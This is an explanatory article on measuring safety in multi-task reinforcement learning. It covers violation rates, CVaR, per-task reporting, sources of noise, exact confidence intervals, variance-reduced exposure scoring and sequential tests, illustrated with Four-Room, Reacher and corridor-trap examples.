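The magnitudes that Zhang and colleagues published seem to use this second average, despite the stated definition. On CarPush, a task in which a simulated car pushes a box to a goal, one standard method had a violation rate of 65.5%, a magnitude of 12.53 and an average cost of 35.03. Under the stated definition, the average cost could be at most about 25 + 0.655 × 12.53 = 33.2, even if every other episode had a cost exactly at the limit of 25. If 12.53 is an average over all episodes, the maximum is about 37.5, which is consistent with the reported cost. The average excess per violating episode would then be about 12.53 / 0.655 = 19.

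Violation frequency and violation magnitude can rank methods differently. On CarCircle, where the car drives around a circular track, the classical Lagrangian method broke the limit in 46.7% of training episodes, with a magnitude of 15.85. A variant with a more elaborate penalty update broke it in 52.8%, with a magnitude of 12.29. The variation between seeds is larger than either gap, so these results don't show which method is safer. With clearer data, the choice would depend on whether harm comes from crossing the limit at all or grows with the excess.

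If each failure has a cost of one and the limit is zero, the violation rate is the probability that an episode has any failure, and the excess averaged over all episodes is the expected number of failures per episode. The violation rate can then be used to check a limit on the probability of failure, and the average excess to check a limit on expected cost. Neither isolates the worst episodes, which requires the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the cost, the average over a chosen fraction of episodes with the highest costs.

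### Variance and uncertain gains

Variance requires no budget or choice of α, but it also penalises unusually good outcomes. Feng and colleagues saw this in their test of a variance-averse agent, which left alone objects that gave a reward 5% of the time.

An agent that penalizes variance can refuse an object that can't hurt it because the object's possible reward has increased. Suppose the agent scores an option as its mean plus β/2 times its variance, with β = −2. An object that pays 1 with probability 0.05 has a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0475, so it scores just above zero and the agent takes it. If the reward doubles to 2 at the same odds, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so the score drops to −0.09 and the agent refuses the object.

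The variance formula causes this fault, not risk aversion itself. The full entropic utility, which the formula approximates, scores the larger prize higher, at 0.025 against 0.022 for the smaller one. CVaR over the worst 10% of attempts neither penalises nor rewards the prize, because those attempts win nothing. If reaching the object took even a small effort, an agent maximising this CVaR would leave it too.

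Variance can still be a useful measure of risk. When Feng and colleagues restored the original random traps, the variance-averse method was about as safe as their constrained one in both Four-Room and Reacher. Large unexpected outcomes in those tasks are losses, so avoiding variance mostly means avoiding harm. Variance is also calculated from every episode, whereas CVaR over the worst 10% discards the rest. It also distinguishes the two rare corridor traps, which have variances of 4.75 and 24.75 but the same CVaR.

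An evaluator who wants to keep these advantages can use semivariance, which is calculated like variance but counts only outcomes below the mean. Semivariance is 4.51 for the corridor trap and 0.24 for a 5% chance of winning 10, although the two have the same variance.

### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on who bears the loss and whether they can recover from it.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
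| What does the policy earn over many episodes? | mean return |
| What happens in a typical episode? | median return |
| How bad are the worst episodes? | CVaR of return, and CVaR of penalties or costs alone |
| How likely is an episode to contain any failure? | share of episodes with at least one activation |
| How much harm will accumulate? | expected cost |
| How often, and by how much, does the agent exceed a budget? | violation rate, with the excess averaged over all episodes |
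| How predictable is the return? | variance, or semivariance if only losses matter |

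## Breaking results down by task

An evaluator can compute any of these measures for a whole test or for each task. When a test includes many tasks, a single total can hide when and why the agent takes risks, because the reward for entering a hazard varies by task.

Suppose the two-route corridor comes in ten versions. In eight of them the trap route pays 0.2 more than the side passage before penalties, and in the other two it pays 3 more. The trap costs 0.5 per crossing on average, so a risk-neutral agent uses the side passage in the first eight tasks and the trap route in the last two. A careless agent ignores the rewards and takes the trap route on one crossing in five, whatever the task. Each agent makes 1,000 crossings per task, with these expected failures:

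| Tasks | Extra reward on the trap route | Failures per task, risk-neutral agent | Failures per task, careless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 50 | 10 |
| Total for all 10 | | 100 | 100 |

The totals are equal. If the agents were then deployed where the trap route always gave 3 more reward, the risk-neutral agent would fail five times as often.

Four-Room varies the incentive in the same way, by redrawing object values between −1 and 1 for every task. When only the goal reward is left to collect, an activation reduces the agent's total reward by 3, which averages 0.15 per exposure. Ignoring discounting, a risk-neutral agent should accept one exposure only for an object worth more than 0.15, and a given class exceeds that value in 42.5% of tasks. In one task out of eight, all three classes have negative values, so the agent has no incentive to accept exposure for any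 object.

### Reusing old policies when rewards change

An agent that had to learn each of these tasks from scratch would repeat a lot of work, since only the object values change. Gimelfarb and colleagues avoided this with successor features, which separate what a policy does from what a task pays for it. For each stored policy, the agent learns how many objects of each class the policy collects on average, how often it reaches the goal and how often it fails. These expected counts are the successor features ψ. A task supplies a list of values w, and the policy's expected return in that task is

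$$Q = \psi^{\top} w.$$

In a simplified example with two classes of object, the goal is worth 1 and a failure carries a penalty of 2. In task 1, squares are worth 0.5 and triangles −0.5. In task 2, squares are worth 0.2 and triangles 0.9.

| Policy | Squares | Triangles | Goal | Failures | Return, task 1 | Return, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 3.6 |

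At each step the agent takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy. It can therefore switch from A to B as soon as the object values change, without further training. The risk-averse version also stores how much the counts vary and penalizes policies with variable returns.

An agent with stored cautious policies may still act incautiously in a new task, depending on how it compares them. In a 5 × 5 grid with two types of trap, Gimelfarb and colleagues computed one risk-averse policy for a task where both types carried a penalty of 20 and another for a task where neither carried a penalty. They then set a task where only one type carried the penalty of 20. An agent that compared the old policies by entropic utility found the best risk-averse route by joining parts of both, while one that compared them by average return missed it.

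Successor features usually assume that tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in reward. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove this limitation. On grid tasks with unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics, its method reached 93.6% policy accuracy, against 86.8% when only the rewards varied in training. In Four-Room, the dynamics don't vary and the traps never move, so a fall in failures from task to task shows that the agent still avoids known dangerous cells when the rewards change. It doesn't show that the agent would cope with traps in new places.

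### The Four-Room results

The Four-Room grid contains 18 objects, six of each class, which reappear in the same cells at the start of every episode. An agent spends 20,000 steps on each task, in episodes of at most 200 steps, before the environment draws new values. After 128 tasks, it has taken 2.56 million steps.

Gimelfarb and colleagues ran risk-neutral and risk-averse versions of two methods, successor features and probabilistic policy reuse, 30 times each. Probabilistic policy reuse sometimes follows old policies, favouring those that have earned the most reward on the current task. Its risk-averse version penalises actions whose results are hard to predict.

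Among the agents with successor features, failures per task fell for the risk-averse agent and rose slightly for the risk-neutral one. With its risk-aversion setting at −2, the risk-averse agent gave up some reward but still collected far more than either version of policy reuse. Risk-averse policy reuse also learned to avoid the traps, though it failed slightly more often.

The total number of failures over the sequence could not have shown these trends. An agent whose failures fall steadily from 60 on the first task to 20 on the last fails 5,120 times over 128 tasks. An agent that fails 40 times on every task has the same total, but on the last task it fails twice as often as the agent that improved.

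Gimelfarb and colleagues also varied the strength of risk aversion. Moving the setting from 0 to −4 reduced cumulative reward by about 25% for the successor-feature agent and about 75% for the policy-reuse agent. One agent's setting multiplies the variance of returns and the other's multiplies the size of prediction errors, so the same change may make one agent more cautious than the other. But the successor-feature agent generally had fewer failures at each setting, so extra caution can't explain why the policy-reuse agent lost more reward.

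The baseline's tuning also matters. At every risk setting, Gimelfarb and colleagues chose the policy-reuse parameters that gave the highest cumulative return. Other parameters might have produced fewer failures but even lower return.

The 25% figure is a total, so an agent could lose that much reward by doing slightly worse everywhere, or by giving up the valuable objects near traps and collecting the rest as before. An evaluator would want only the second pattern from a cautious agent, and the visit maps from the 27 unseen tasks support that pattern. The risk-averse and risk-neutral agents differed especially clearly in 11 of those tasks: the nine in which the second class was worth 1, and two in which the first class was worth 1 and the second −1. If the agents had behaved identically in the other 16, the average difference across all 27 tasks would have been 41% of the average across those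 11.

### Few failures because the arm missed the target

The robot arm in Reacher has 12 possible targets. Gimelfarb and colleagues trained agents on four of them in turn, for 200,000 steps each, and kept the other eight for testing. Hazards surrounded two of the training targets and four of the test targets. They tested the agents every 5,000 steps, averaging over five episodes each time, and ran the experiment 10 times.

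All four agents in the main comparison used C51, an algorithm that learns the distribution of returns as well as their average. Two had successor features, and the other two received the target's position as an input instead. In each pair, one agent was risk-neutral and the other was risk-averse.

On the test targets, the risk-averse agent with successor features failed considerably less often than the risk-neutral agent with them. The two agents without successor features failed often early in training and less often later. Gimelfarb and colleagues attribute the drop in failures for the risk-neutral agent of this pair mainly to its poor performance on some of the test targets, although the failure curves alone would suggest that both agents had learned to avoid the hazards. Traces of the arm's movement showed that the risk-averse agent without successor features also couldn't reliably find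 some targets, and it had done badly on two of the four training targets.

Reacher's own reward formula shows how return exposes this problem. The table gives the average result of a 500-step episode for three ways of approaching a target with a hazard around it:

| Behaviour | Return after penalties | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rests on the target | 447.5 | 17.5 |
| Waits at the hazard's edge and slips inside for 10 steps | 379 | 0.35 |
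| Stops 0.2 from the target, outside every hazard | 100 | 0 |

The arm that misses the target has the fewest failures and by far the lowest return. When the target has no hazard, a cautious but capable arm can rest on it and earn nearly 500, while an arm that stops 0.2 short again earns 100. Low returns only on hazardous targets therefore suggest caution, while low returns on both kinds of target suggest that the arm can't do the task.

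Feng and colleagues plotted failures and safe reward separately for each of the eight test targets in a version of Reacher where every step in a hazard has a fixed cost. The failure axes extend to between 300 and 500 for four targets and to between 125 and 200 for the rest. If the plots follow the order of the target list, the higher axes belong to the four targets with hazards around them. An average over all eight would mix targets where entering a hazard increases reward with targets where it doesn't.

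### Setting up a per-task comparison

Before training, the evaluator draws the tasks, saves them, and gives every method the same list in the same order. The order matters because an agent that reuses old policies starts each task with what it learned on the earlier ones. Gimelfarb and colleagues did not fix their random seeds, so another team repeating the Four-Room experiment would probably have to draw new tasks.

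A shared list also lets the evaluator compare methods task by task, as in this invented example:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, method A | 2 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| Failures, method B | 1 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

B has fewer failures on every task, by an average of 2, and the differences have a standard deviation of only 1. The standard deviation across tasks is above 10 for each method, so if the two methods had been run on different tasks, the gap between their means could not have been distinguished from chance.

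Training tasks and unseen tasks need separate results, because an agent can remain skilled on a new task but stop behaving safely. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Their settings included a simulated quadcopter and a language model doing customer-management work. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

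Slutzky and colleagues argue that the safe way to do a task can depend on the task in a more complicated way than the way one would do it if safety didn't matter, and they prove a version of this for many linear control problems. In a navigation task, for example, moving the goal slightly also moves the direct route slightly, but the safe route may switch from one side of a hazard to the other.

**Normalising the returns.** Some tasks pay more than others, so returns need a common scale before anyone averages them. For Reacher, Gimelfarb and colleagues used

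$$G_n = \frac{G-\bar G_b}{\bar G_a-\bar G_b}.$$

Here G is the agent's return on a task. The terms b and a are the average returns of a standard C51 agent before and after training on that task, over 10 runs from scratch.

Because the standard agent is risk-neutral, a score of 1 means different things on different targets. Suppose that agent earns 0 before training and rests on the target afterwards. It earns 500 without a hazard, which a perfectly cautious arm can match. With a hazard, it earns 447.5 after penalties, while the cautious arm can earn only about 380 and scores 0.85. Using the best safe return as the top of the scale corrects this, as in the button room.

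*Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 1. It also limits scores to between 0 and 1, then multiplies them by 1,000. The lower limit hides large penalties. If a random policy earns a reward of 0 and an expert earns 10, an agent that averages −40 scores 0, the same as the random policy. Without the limit, it would score −4,000, and the dangerous task would clearly pull down the average.

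Failures should remain plain counts or rates, plotted for each task beside the safe and unsafe reward. Plots of reward per task are already familiar in this field. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, includes them for Four Rooms and Reacher. The extra curves can be drawn from the same log as the reward curves.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports success and safety rates side by side for each task. It tests models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, and it counts the episodes in which a robot succeeds while breaking a safety rule. Splitting the results by task makes each rate less precise, so the benchmark gives a 95% interval for every rate. In one set of results with 20 episodes per task, the interval runs from 84% to 100% even if all 20 episodes are safe.

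### The spread and the worst task

A mean over tasks can also hide very bad results on a few of them. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a short track on which the agent must survive five steps to reach the goal. The agent slips with probability p on each step, and each task has its own p, so the chance of success on a task is (1 − p)⁵.

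Suppose p is 0.01 in 90% of tasks and 0.3 in the other 10%. The agent succeeds 95% of the time on the common tasks and 17% of the time on the rest, for a mean of 87%. A set of tasks that all had p = 0.027 would give the same mean. Schnitzer and colleagues distinguish such cases by asking what share of tasks meets a chosen standard:

$$S(B)=\Pr_{\text{task}}\left[J_{\text{task}}\ge B\right],$$

where J is the agent's average performance on a task and B is the standard. If B is an 80% success rate, the share is 90% for the mixed tasks and 100% for the uniform ones.

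They call this share the policy's safety, but it measures safety in the ordinary sense only if J does. If J is the average return, an agent that gets a higher return by crossing hazards can meet the standard on every task. To measure safety around hazards, J could instead be the probability of finishing an episode without a failure.

The return on the worst task is worth reporting separately. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026), a method that gathers more data on difficult tasks improved results by raising the worst-task return, not by doing better on easy tasks. In one set of six tasks, the methods differed on the two hardest and performed similarly on the other four.

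With many tasks and few episodes per task, the highest observed failure rate is partly due to chance. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of failure per episode on each of 100 tasks, and the evaluator runs 20 episodes per task. There is an 80% chance that the agent will fail four or more times on at least one task, a failure rate of at least 20%. The evaluator can check whether the apparent worst task is really more dangerous by running new episodes on it.

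### What averaging over blocks hides

Feng and colleagues' Four-Room plots average results over eight tasks. This reduces 128 noisy results to 16, which makes a long trend easier to see. But a block with two failures on each of seven tasks and 58 on the eighth then looks the same as a block with nine failures on every task.

Consecutive tasks have unrelated object values, so a block combines tasks with very different incentives. About two-thirds of eight-task blocks contain at least one task in which every class has a negative value. A rise in failures from one block to the next could mean that the agent has become less careful, or that more of the valuable objects happened to lie near traps.

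Grouping tasks by incentive reduces the noise without this confusion. The evaluator can sort the 128 tasks by the total value of the positive objects in the dangerous rooms, then average failures within each group. Failures should rise with that value for a risk-neutral agent but stay nearly flat for a strongly risk-averse one, since most of its failures would come from random exploration. A separate plot in the original order, with individual tasks as faint points behind the average, still shows whether the agent is improving.

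### When almost every layout is harmless

Grouping becomes essential when dangerous tasks are rare. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses an 8 × 8 gridworld in which each task is a different layout, fully visible to the agent. The agent earns 1 at the goal, loses 1 for a trap and loses 0.01 per step, with at most 10 steps per episode. Of the 52,000 layouts in each experiment, 51,920 have no traps. The other 80, about 0.15%, have a trap density of 0.75.

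Suppose one agent loses 1 more than necessary on every trap-filled layout and plays the rest perfectly, which lowers its mean return by 0.0015. A second agent handles the traps perfectly but wastes one step on every trap-free layout, which lowers its mean return by 0.01. The second agent therefore ranks well below the first on mean return, although it is only slightly slow.

Schwarzer and Niekum report the worst regret separately from the mean return. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected return on a layout and the best possible. They fine-tuned agents so that the worst regret on a large set of layouts would be easier to predict from a small one. This raised the mean return on the original training layouts by 27% and cut the worst regret on unseen layouts by a factor of 3.5. Ordinary training for higher return raised the mean return by 18% and cut the worst regret by a factor of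 2.6.

Nearly all of the gain in mean return must have come from harmless layouts. The mean rose 27% from about 0.76, a gain of about 0.2. Trap-filled layouts occurred only 0.15% of the time, so even an improvement of 10 on each would have added only 0.015 to the mean.

Reporting the worst case doesn't help if the test contains no dangerous layouts. The small sets in this study had 96 layouts, with 0.15 trap-filled ones on average, so a random set of that size has an 86% chance of containing none. Running 1,000 episodes on each layout wouldn't change that chance. The large sets had 1,920 layouts, about three of them trap-filled.

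An evaluator who knows that such layouts exist can test them as a separate group, for example 100 trap-filled layouts and 100 ordinary ones, and weight the two results by how often each kind occurs to get an overall mean. Testing this way does no harm in a simulator, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during evaluation. An evaluator who doesn't know what the rare layouts look like has to sample more layouts. If 0.15% of layouts are of the rare kind, the evaluator needs about 2,000 samples for a 95% chance of including at least one.

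## How many episodes and runs are enough

If an evaluator repeats a test, the failure rate will usually change. The trap may fire on different exposures, and other details of an episode can vary too, such as the starting position, slips and the agent's random choices among actions. If the evaluator draws new tasks, some will be more dangerous than others, and an agent retrained from a new random seed may follow a different policy. Running more episodes reduces only the noise from the trap and the other details that vary between episodes. To reduce the noise from task selection and training, the evaluator needs more tasks and more training runs.

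### Four sources of noise

Suppose the evaluator tests S trained agents on the same M tasks, with E episodes per task. The variance of the average failure rate is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{task}}}{SM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{act}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{SME} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{M}.$$

Here σ²_act is the noise from activations, and σ²_rest is the noise from everything else within an episode. The run term covers real differences between trained agents, and the run × task term covers tasks that are harder for one trained agent than for another. The last term covers tasks that are harder for every agent, which matters for claims about new tasks but cancels when two methods are compared on the same tasks.

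*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) uses this formula with a single term for the noise within episodes. The study trained 30 agents of each of two designs to pick up a ball in a small grid world, then replayed every saved agent three times. About ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success rate. Using a yes/no verdict on whether each run had learned the task would have required about a hundred pairs, because 76% of the variation in that verdict was test noise. Classifying each run as safe or unsafe discards information in the same way, so it is better to record each run's failure rate.

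When hazards are rare, most of the variance between episodes can come from whether the hazard activates. An agent that randomly crosses the corridor trap in half of its episodes fails in 2.5% of all episodes. The variance between episodes is 0.0244, of which activations contribute 0.0238, or 97%.

### More episodes cannot replace more runs

Suppose a training method produces agents that fail in 5% of episodes on average, but the rate varies between agents with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The table gives the standard error of the estimated average:

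| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 1.65 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 1.35 points |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 1.18 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.83 points |

Spreading 500 episodes over 20 agents gives a better estimate than running 50,000 episodes on five. If the standard deviation between agents is 3 points, the standard error with five agents cannot fall below 3/√5, or 1.34 points, however many episodes each agent runs.

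A claim about one finished policy doesn't need more training runs. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests policies as a customer would, without access to their internals, and runs 10,000 episodes in each test condition. It trains one policy per algorithm from a single seed, so its results can justify accepting or rejecting a policy, but not a claim that the algorithm usually produces safe ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, one seed can support a measurement whose variance the evaluator can bound from within the trial, but not a claim about a small training gain or about stability between runs.

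The first few extra runs narrow the confidence interval most. A standard 95% interval for a mean extends 9.0 standard deviations either side of the mean with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Tomilin and colleagues also found that intervals in their benchmark narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. They chose to use ten.

Ten training runs give only a rough estimate of how often a method produces a dangerous agent. Even if all ten agents are safe, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe agents the method produces is 26%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 training seeds, and its interval for an outcome that none of them produced still extends to 7.1%.

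Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues point out in *PyDSMC* that developers often train several agents and deploy the best. The test used to choose that agent tends to make it look safer than it is. If ten agents all have a true failure rate of 5% and each is tested on 100 episodes, there is a 72% chance that the best of them will fail in two episodes or fewer. The chosen agent therefore needs to be tested on new episodes to estimate its failure rate.

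### Exact intervals for a failure rate

For a single policy with independent episodes, the number of failing episodes follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper–Pearson method gives an interval that is valid at any sample size. The ends of a 95% interval are the failure rates at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed count or more (lower end) and the observed count or fewer (upper end). Five failures in 100 episodes give an interval from 1.6% to 11.3%, and 50 in 1,000 give 3.7% to 6.5%.

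With no failures, the lower end is zero and the evaluator can put the whole 5% into the upper end. The bound q then satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so

$$q = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 clean episodes the bound is 2.95%. Excluding a failure rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean episodes.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of one exposure to a trap in each episode, and the trap fires on 5% of exposures. The agent's failure rate is 0.5% per episode, so it has a 61% chance of completing 100 episodes without a failure.

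Common approximations of confidence intervals do worst when a test records no failures. Gros and colleagues' tool performs deep statistical model checking: it runs a neural network policy many times and computes a confidence interval for a property of its behaviour. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), earlier tools needed a formal model of the environment, but this one works with any simulator that uses the standard Gymnasium interface. In one grid test, the agent had no collisions in 1,000 episodes, and the tool's default method gave an interval from 0 to 0 because it calculates the width from the variation in the sample, and all the results were identical. The exact upper bound on the collision probability is 0.3%. The tool also offers the Clopper–Pearson method, which evaluators should use when failures are rare.

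A few failures greatly increase the number of episodes needed. GS and colleagues calculate that to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, an evaluator needs 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one does, 105 if two do and 306 if ten do. When the true rate is close to the limit, even a very long test can be inconclusive. One of their simulated cars failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes, but they rejected it because the upper bound on its failure rate, corrected for testing nine noise settings, was 5.10%.

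These intervals assume independent episodes. Ten episodes on each of ten layouts are not 100 independent episodes if some layouts are much more dangerous than others. The intervals also apply only to rates. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) develops intervals with similar guarantees for quantiles and CVaR.

### Telling two agents apart

Comparing two policies takes more episodes than measuring one. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of episodes per agent is approximately

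$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,q_1(1-q_1)+q_2(1-q_2)\,]}{(q_1-q_2)^2},$$

where q₁ and q₂ are the true failure rates. Telling 5% from 3% takes about 1,500 episodes per agent. Telling 5% from 1% takes about 280, and telling 5% from 4% about 6,700.

The evaluator can reduce these numbers by removing the noise from activations or by making both agents face the same random events.

### Removing activation noise when p is known

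In a simulated test, the evaluator usually chose the activation probability p, so they don't need to estimate it from the failures. Only the agent's exposures to the hazard are unknown.

**When an activation changes nothing else.** If the agent loses some reward and carries on exactly as before, the evaluator can replace the number of activations A in an episode with p times the number of exposures K. Both have the same average, but

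$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = p^2\,\mathrm{Var}(K) + p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[K],$$

and p × K has only the first term. It is therefore never noisier than counting activations, and it removes all the noise when every episode has the same number of exposures.

**When an activation ends the episode.** The evaluator switches activation off, lets each episode run to its normal end, counts the exposures k and gives the episode the score

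$$s = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

This is the earlier formula for the chance of at least one activation, and its average over episodes estimates the failure rate.

To see why it works, imagine that the simulator draws an activation result for every exposure in the switched-off episode but ignores it. The real episode would have followed the same path up to the first activation. It would therefore have failed exactly when at least one of the k draws was an activation. Let Z be 1 if the real episode fails and 0 if it doesn't. For a given path, the average of Z is s, so Z and s have the same overall average. The variance of Z splits into two parts:

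$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathbb{E}[s(1-s)] \ge \mathrm{Var}(s).$$

The second part cannot be negative, so the score never has more variance than counting failures does. The two variances are equal only if s is always 0 or 1.

Scoring episodes instead of counting failures can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. For the agent with a 10% chance of one exposure per episode, the score is 0.05 in a tenth of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its variance is 22 times smaller than that of the failure count, so 100 scored episodes give about as precise an estimate as counting failures in 2,200. The chance of seeing no exposures in 100 episodes is about one in 38,000, while the chance of seeing no failures is 61%.

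Scoring exposures also tightens the bound on the failure rate for an agent that has had none. If an episode can contain at most one exposure, 100 episodes without an exposure put an upper bound of 2.95% on the exposure rate, and so 0.15% on the failure rate. Excluding a failure rate of 0.1% takes 149 episodes without an exposure, instead of 2,995 without a failure.

**Multiplying p by exposures in the wrong setting.** If activations are on and end the episode, p × K still has the right average, but it can be noisier than counting failures. The number of exposures now depends on when the trap happens to fire. Suppose an agent tries to stay in the trap for a fixed number of steps, with p = 0.05:

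| Planned stay | Chance of failure | Variance, counting failures | Variance, p × exposures | Variance, activation-off score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 40% | 0.240 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 30 steps | 79% | 0.169 | 0.271 | 0 |
| 60 steps | 95% | 0.044 | 0.674 | 0 |

For a planned stay of 60 steps, p × K is 0.05 if the trap fires on the first step and 3 if it never fires, so episodes in which the trap never fires are scored as the most dangerous. Counting failures is less noisy than p × K for any planned stay of 26 steps or more. The activation-off score avoids the problem because the trap cannot cut the stay short.

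The calculated score is valid only if p is correct and activations are independent, so it is invalid for a trap that always fires in some episodes and never in the rest. If p varies between hazards, the evaluator multiplies the chances of escaping each one. Until a trap activates, the agent must also take the same path as it would with the traps switched off. An agent that can see a trap arming itself may instead step away in time, since a switched-off trap gives no such warning.

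A different error occurs when the agent reacts to activations. Suppose episodes continue after an activation, and the agent plans to stay 60 steps but leaves as soon as the trap hits it. In a test with activation off, it stays for all 60. The score of 0.95 still correctly gives the chance of at least one failure, because the agent reacts only after the first activation. But the same test would give an expected 60 × 0.05 = 3 failures, although the agent can never have more than one. If the agent learns during the test or carries memory between episodes, the score can also be wrong, because an activation in one episode may change its behaviour in the next.

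**Averaging the return as well.** The same switched-off episode can give an average return for hazards that end the episode. The evaluator multiplies each reward by the chance of having survived long enough to collect it and subtracts the penalty c times the chance of failure:

$$\hat R = \sum_t r_t\,(1-p)^{k_t} - c\,s,$$

where k_t is the number of exposures up to and including step t. In the corridor with a penalty of 10, a single crossing gives 10 × 0.95 − 10 × 0.05 = 9, which is the correct average. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, weight rewards by a survival probability in much the same way during training. In one of their two versions, which they call virtual termination, the agent stops earning credit after a simulated failure but the episode goes on.

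These averaged returns cannot be used to compute CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction of episodes. Every corridor crossing would have a return of 9, so the CVaR over the worst 10% would also be 9. The real returns are either 10 or −10, and their CVaR is 0.

### Shared seeds and resampled runs

An evaluator can give two agents the same starting positions, layouts and activation draws by using the same random seeds for both tests. Suppose agent A crosses the trap once in every episode and agent B crosses it once in 60% of them, so their failure rates are 5% and 3%. In each episode, the simulator decides in advance whether the trap would fire on a crossing and uses that result for both agents. B then fails only in episodes where A also fails. The difference in failures equals 1 in 2% of episodes and 0 in the rest, which reduces its variance from 0.077 to 0.020. The evaluator needs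 about 385 paired episodes instead of 1,500 per agent. With exposure scores in place of failures, the same formula gives about a dozen paired episodes. That is too few for the approximation to be reliable, but it shows how much of the noise came from the trap.

Sharing random numbers between agents works only if the numbers stay aligned. If both agents draw from one long sequence, an extra random action by agent A shifts every later number it draws, and its next hazard activation no longer matches agent B's. The simulator should keep separate sequences for activations, layouts and action choices.

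Methods can share training seeds in the same way. In *Memory or a Clock?*, both designs trained on the same 30 seeds, which fixed the starting weights and the order of the training maps, and the analysis compared the designs seed by seed. Pairing helps only to the extent that a shared seed shifts both methods' results in the same direction. When training is chaotic, the paired results may be only weakly correlated, but the paired analysis is still valid.

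For small numbers of runs, Reveron-Fonseca uses a sign-flip test. If two methods are equivalent, each paired difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. The test computes the average difference for every combination of signs, and the p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the observed one. With five pairs there are 32 combinations, so even if one method wins all five, the p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. At least six pairs are needed to reach the usual 5% level.

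Bootstrapping gives an interval without assuming a particular distribution. To compare two methods, the evaluator:

1. Calculates one difference per pair of runs.
2. Draws the same number of differences at random, allowing repeats, and averages them.
3. Repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages.

The evaluator has to resample runs, not episodes. Suppose one of five agents fails in 20 of its 100 episodes and the other four never fail. Treating all 500 episodes as independent gives a failure rate of 4% with an interval of about 2.5% to 6.1%. Resampling the five runs gives an interval of 0% to 12%. Even that interval is optimistic, because five runs can miss kinds of agent that the method produces only occasionally. If none of the five agents had failed, every resample would have had a failure rate of zero and the interval would have had no width.

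### Stopping a test early

The intervals above don't allow for an evaluator who checks results as they arrive and stops once the answer looks clear, because each extra check is another chance to be misled. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while early results leave certification feasible. An evaluator following their figures might check after 45, 77, 105 and 132 episodes and accept the agent at the first check it passes. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would then pass about 20% of the time, twice the 10% error rate that a 90% bound is meant to allow.

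Sequential tests control the error rate by accounting in advance for repeated checks of the results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP for comparing success rates. The evaluator first sets a maximum number of trials and an allowed rate of false conclusions. STEP divides that allowance over the trials and calculates whether to stop at each possible pair of success counts. In the paper's simulations, repeatedly applying an ordinary fixed-sample test exceeded the error limit, while STEP stayed within it.

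When success rates are low, a sequential test can still need hundreds of trials. In their simulated block-stacking task, two policies succeeded in 0% and 3% of 500 trials. STEP separated them after 225 trials each, while two older sequential tests took 329 and 417. In two hardware comparisons where success rates differed by 8 and 9 percentage points, no method reached a decision within 100 trials. Early stopping saves the most trials when the difference is large, so an evaluator still has to plan for a long test when it may be small.

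STEP needs a yes/no result for each episode, so it cannot use exposure scores. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, removed this limit with N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1. It keeps a running value that starts at 1. After each pair of episodes it multiplies the value by

$$1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}),$$

where r is each policy's score and ξ, between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the value has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare the new policy better when it does. On robot data, N-SCORE reduced the number of trials by up to 70% compared with fixed-sample tests.

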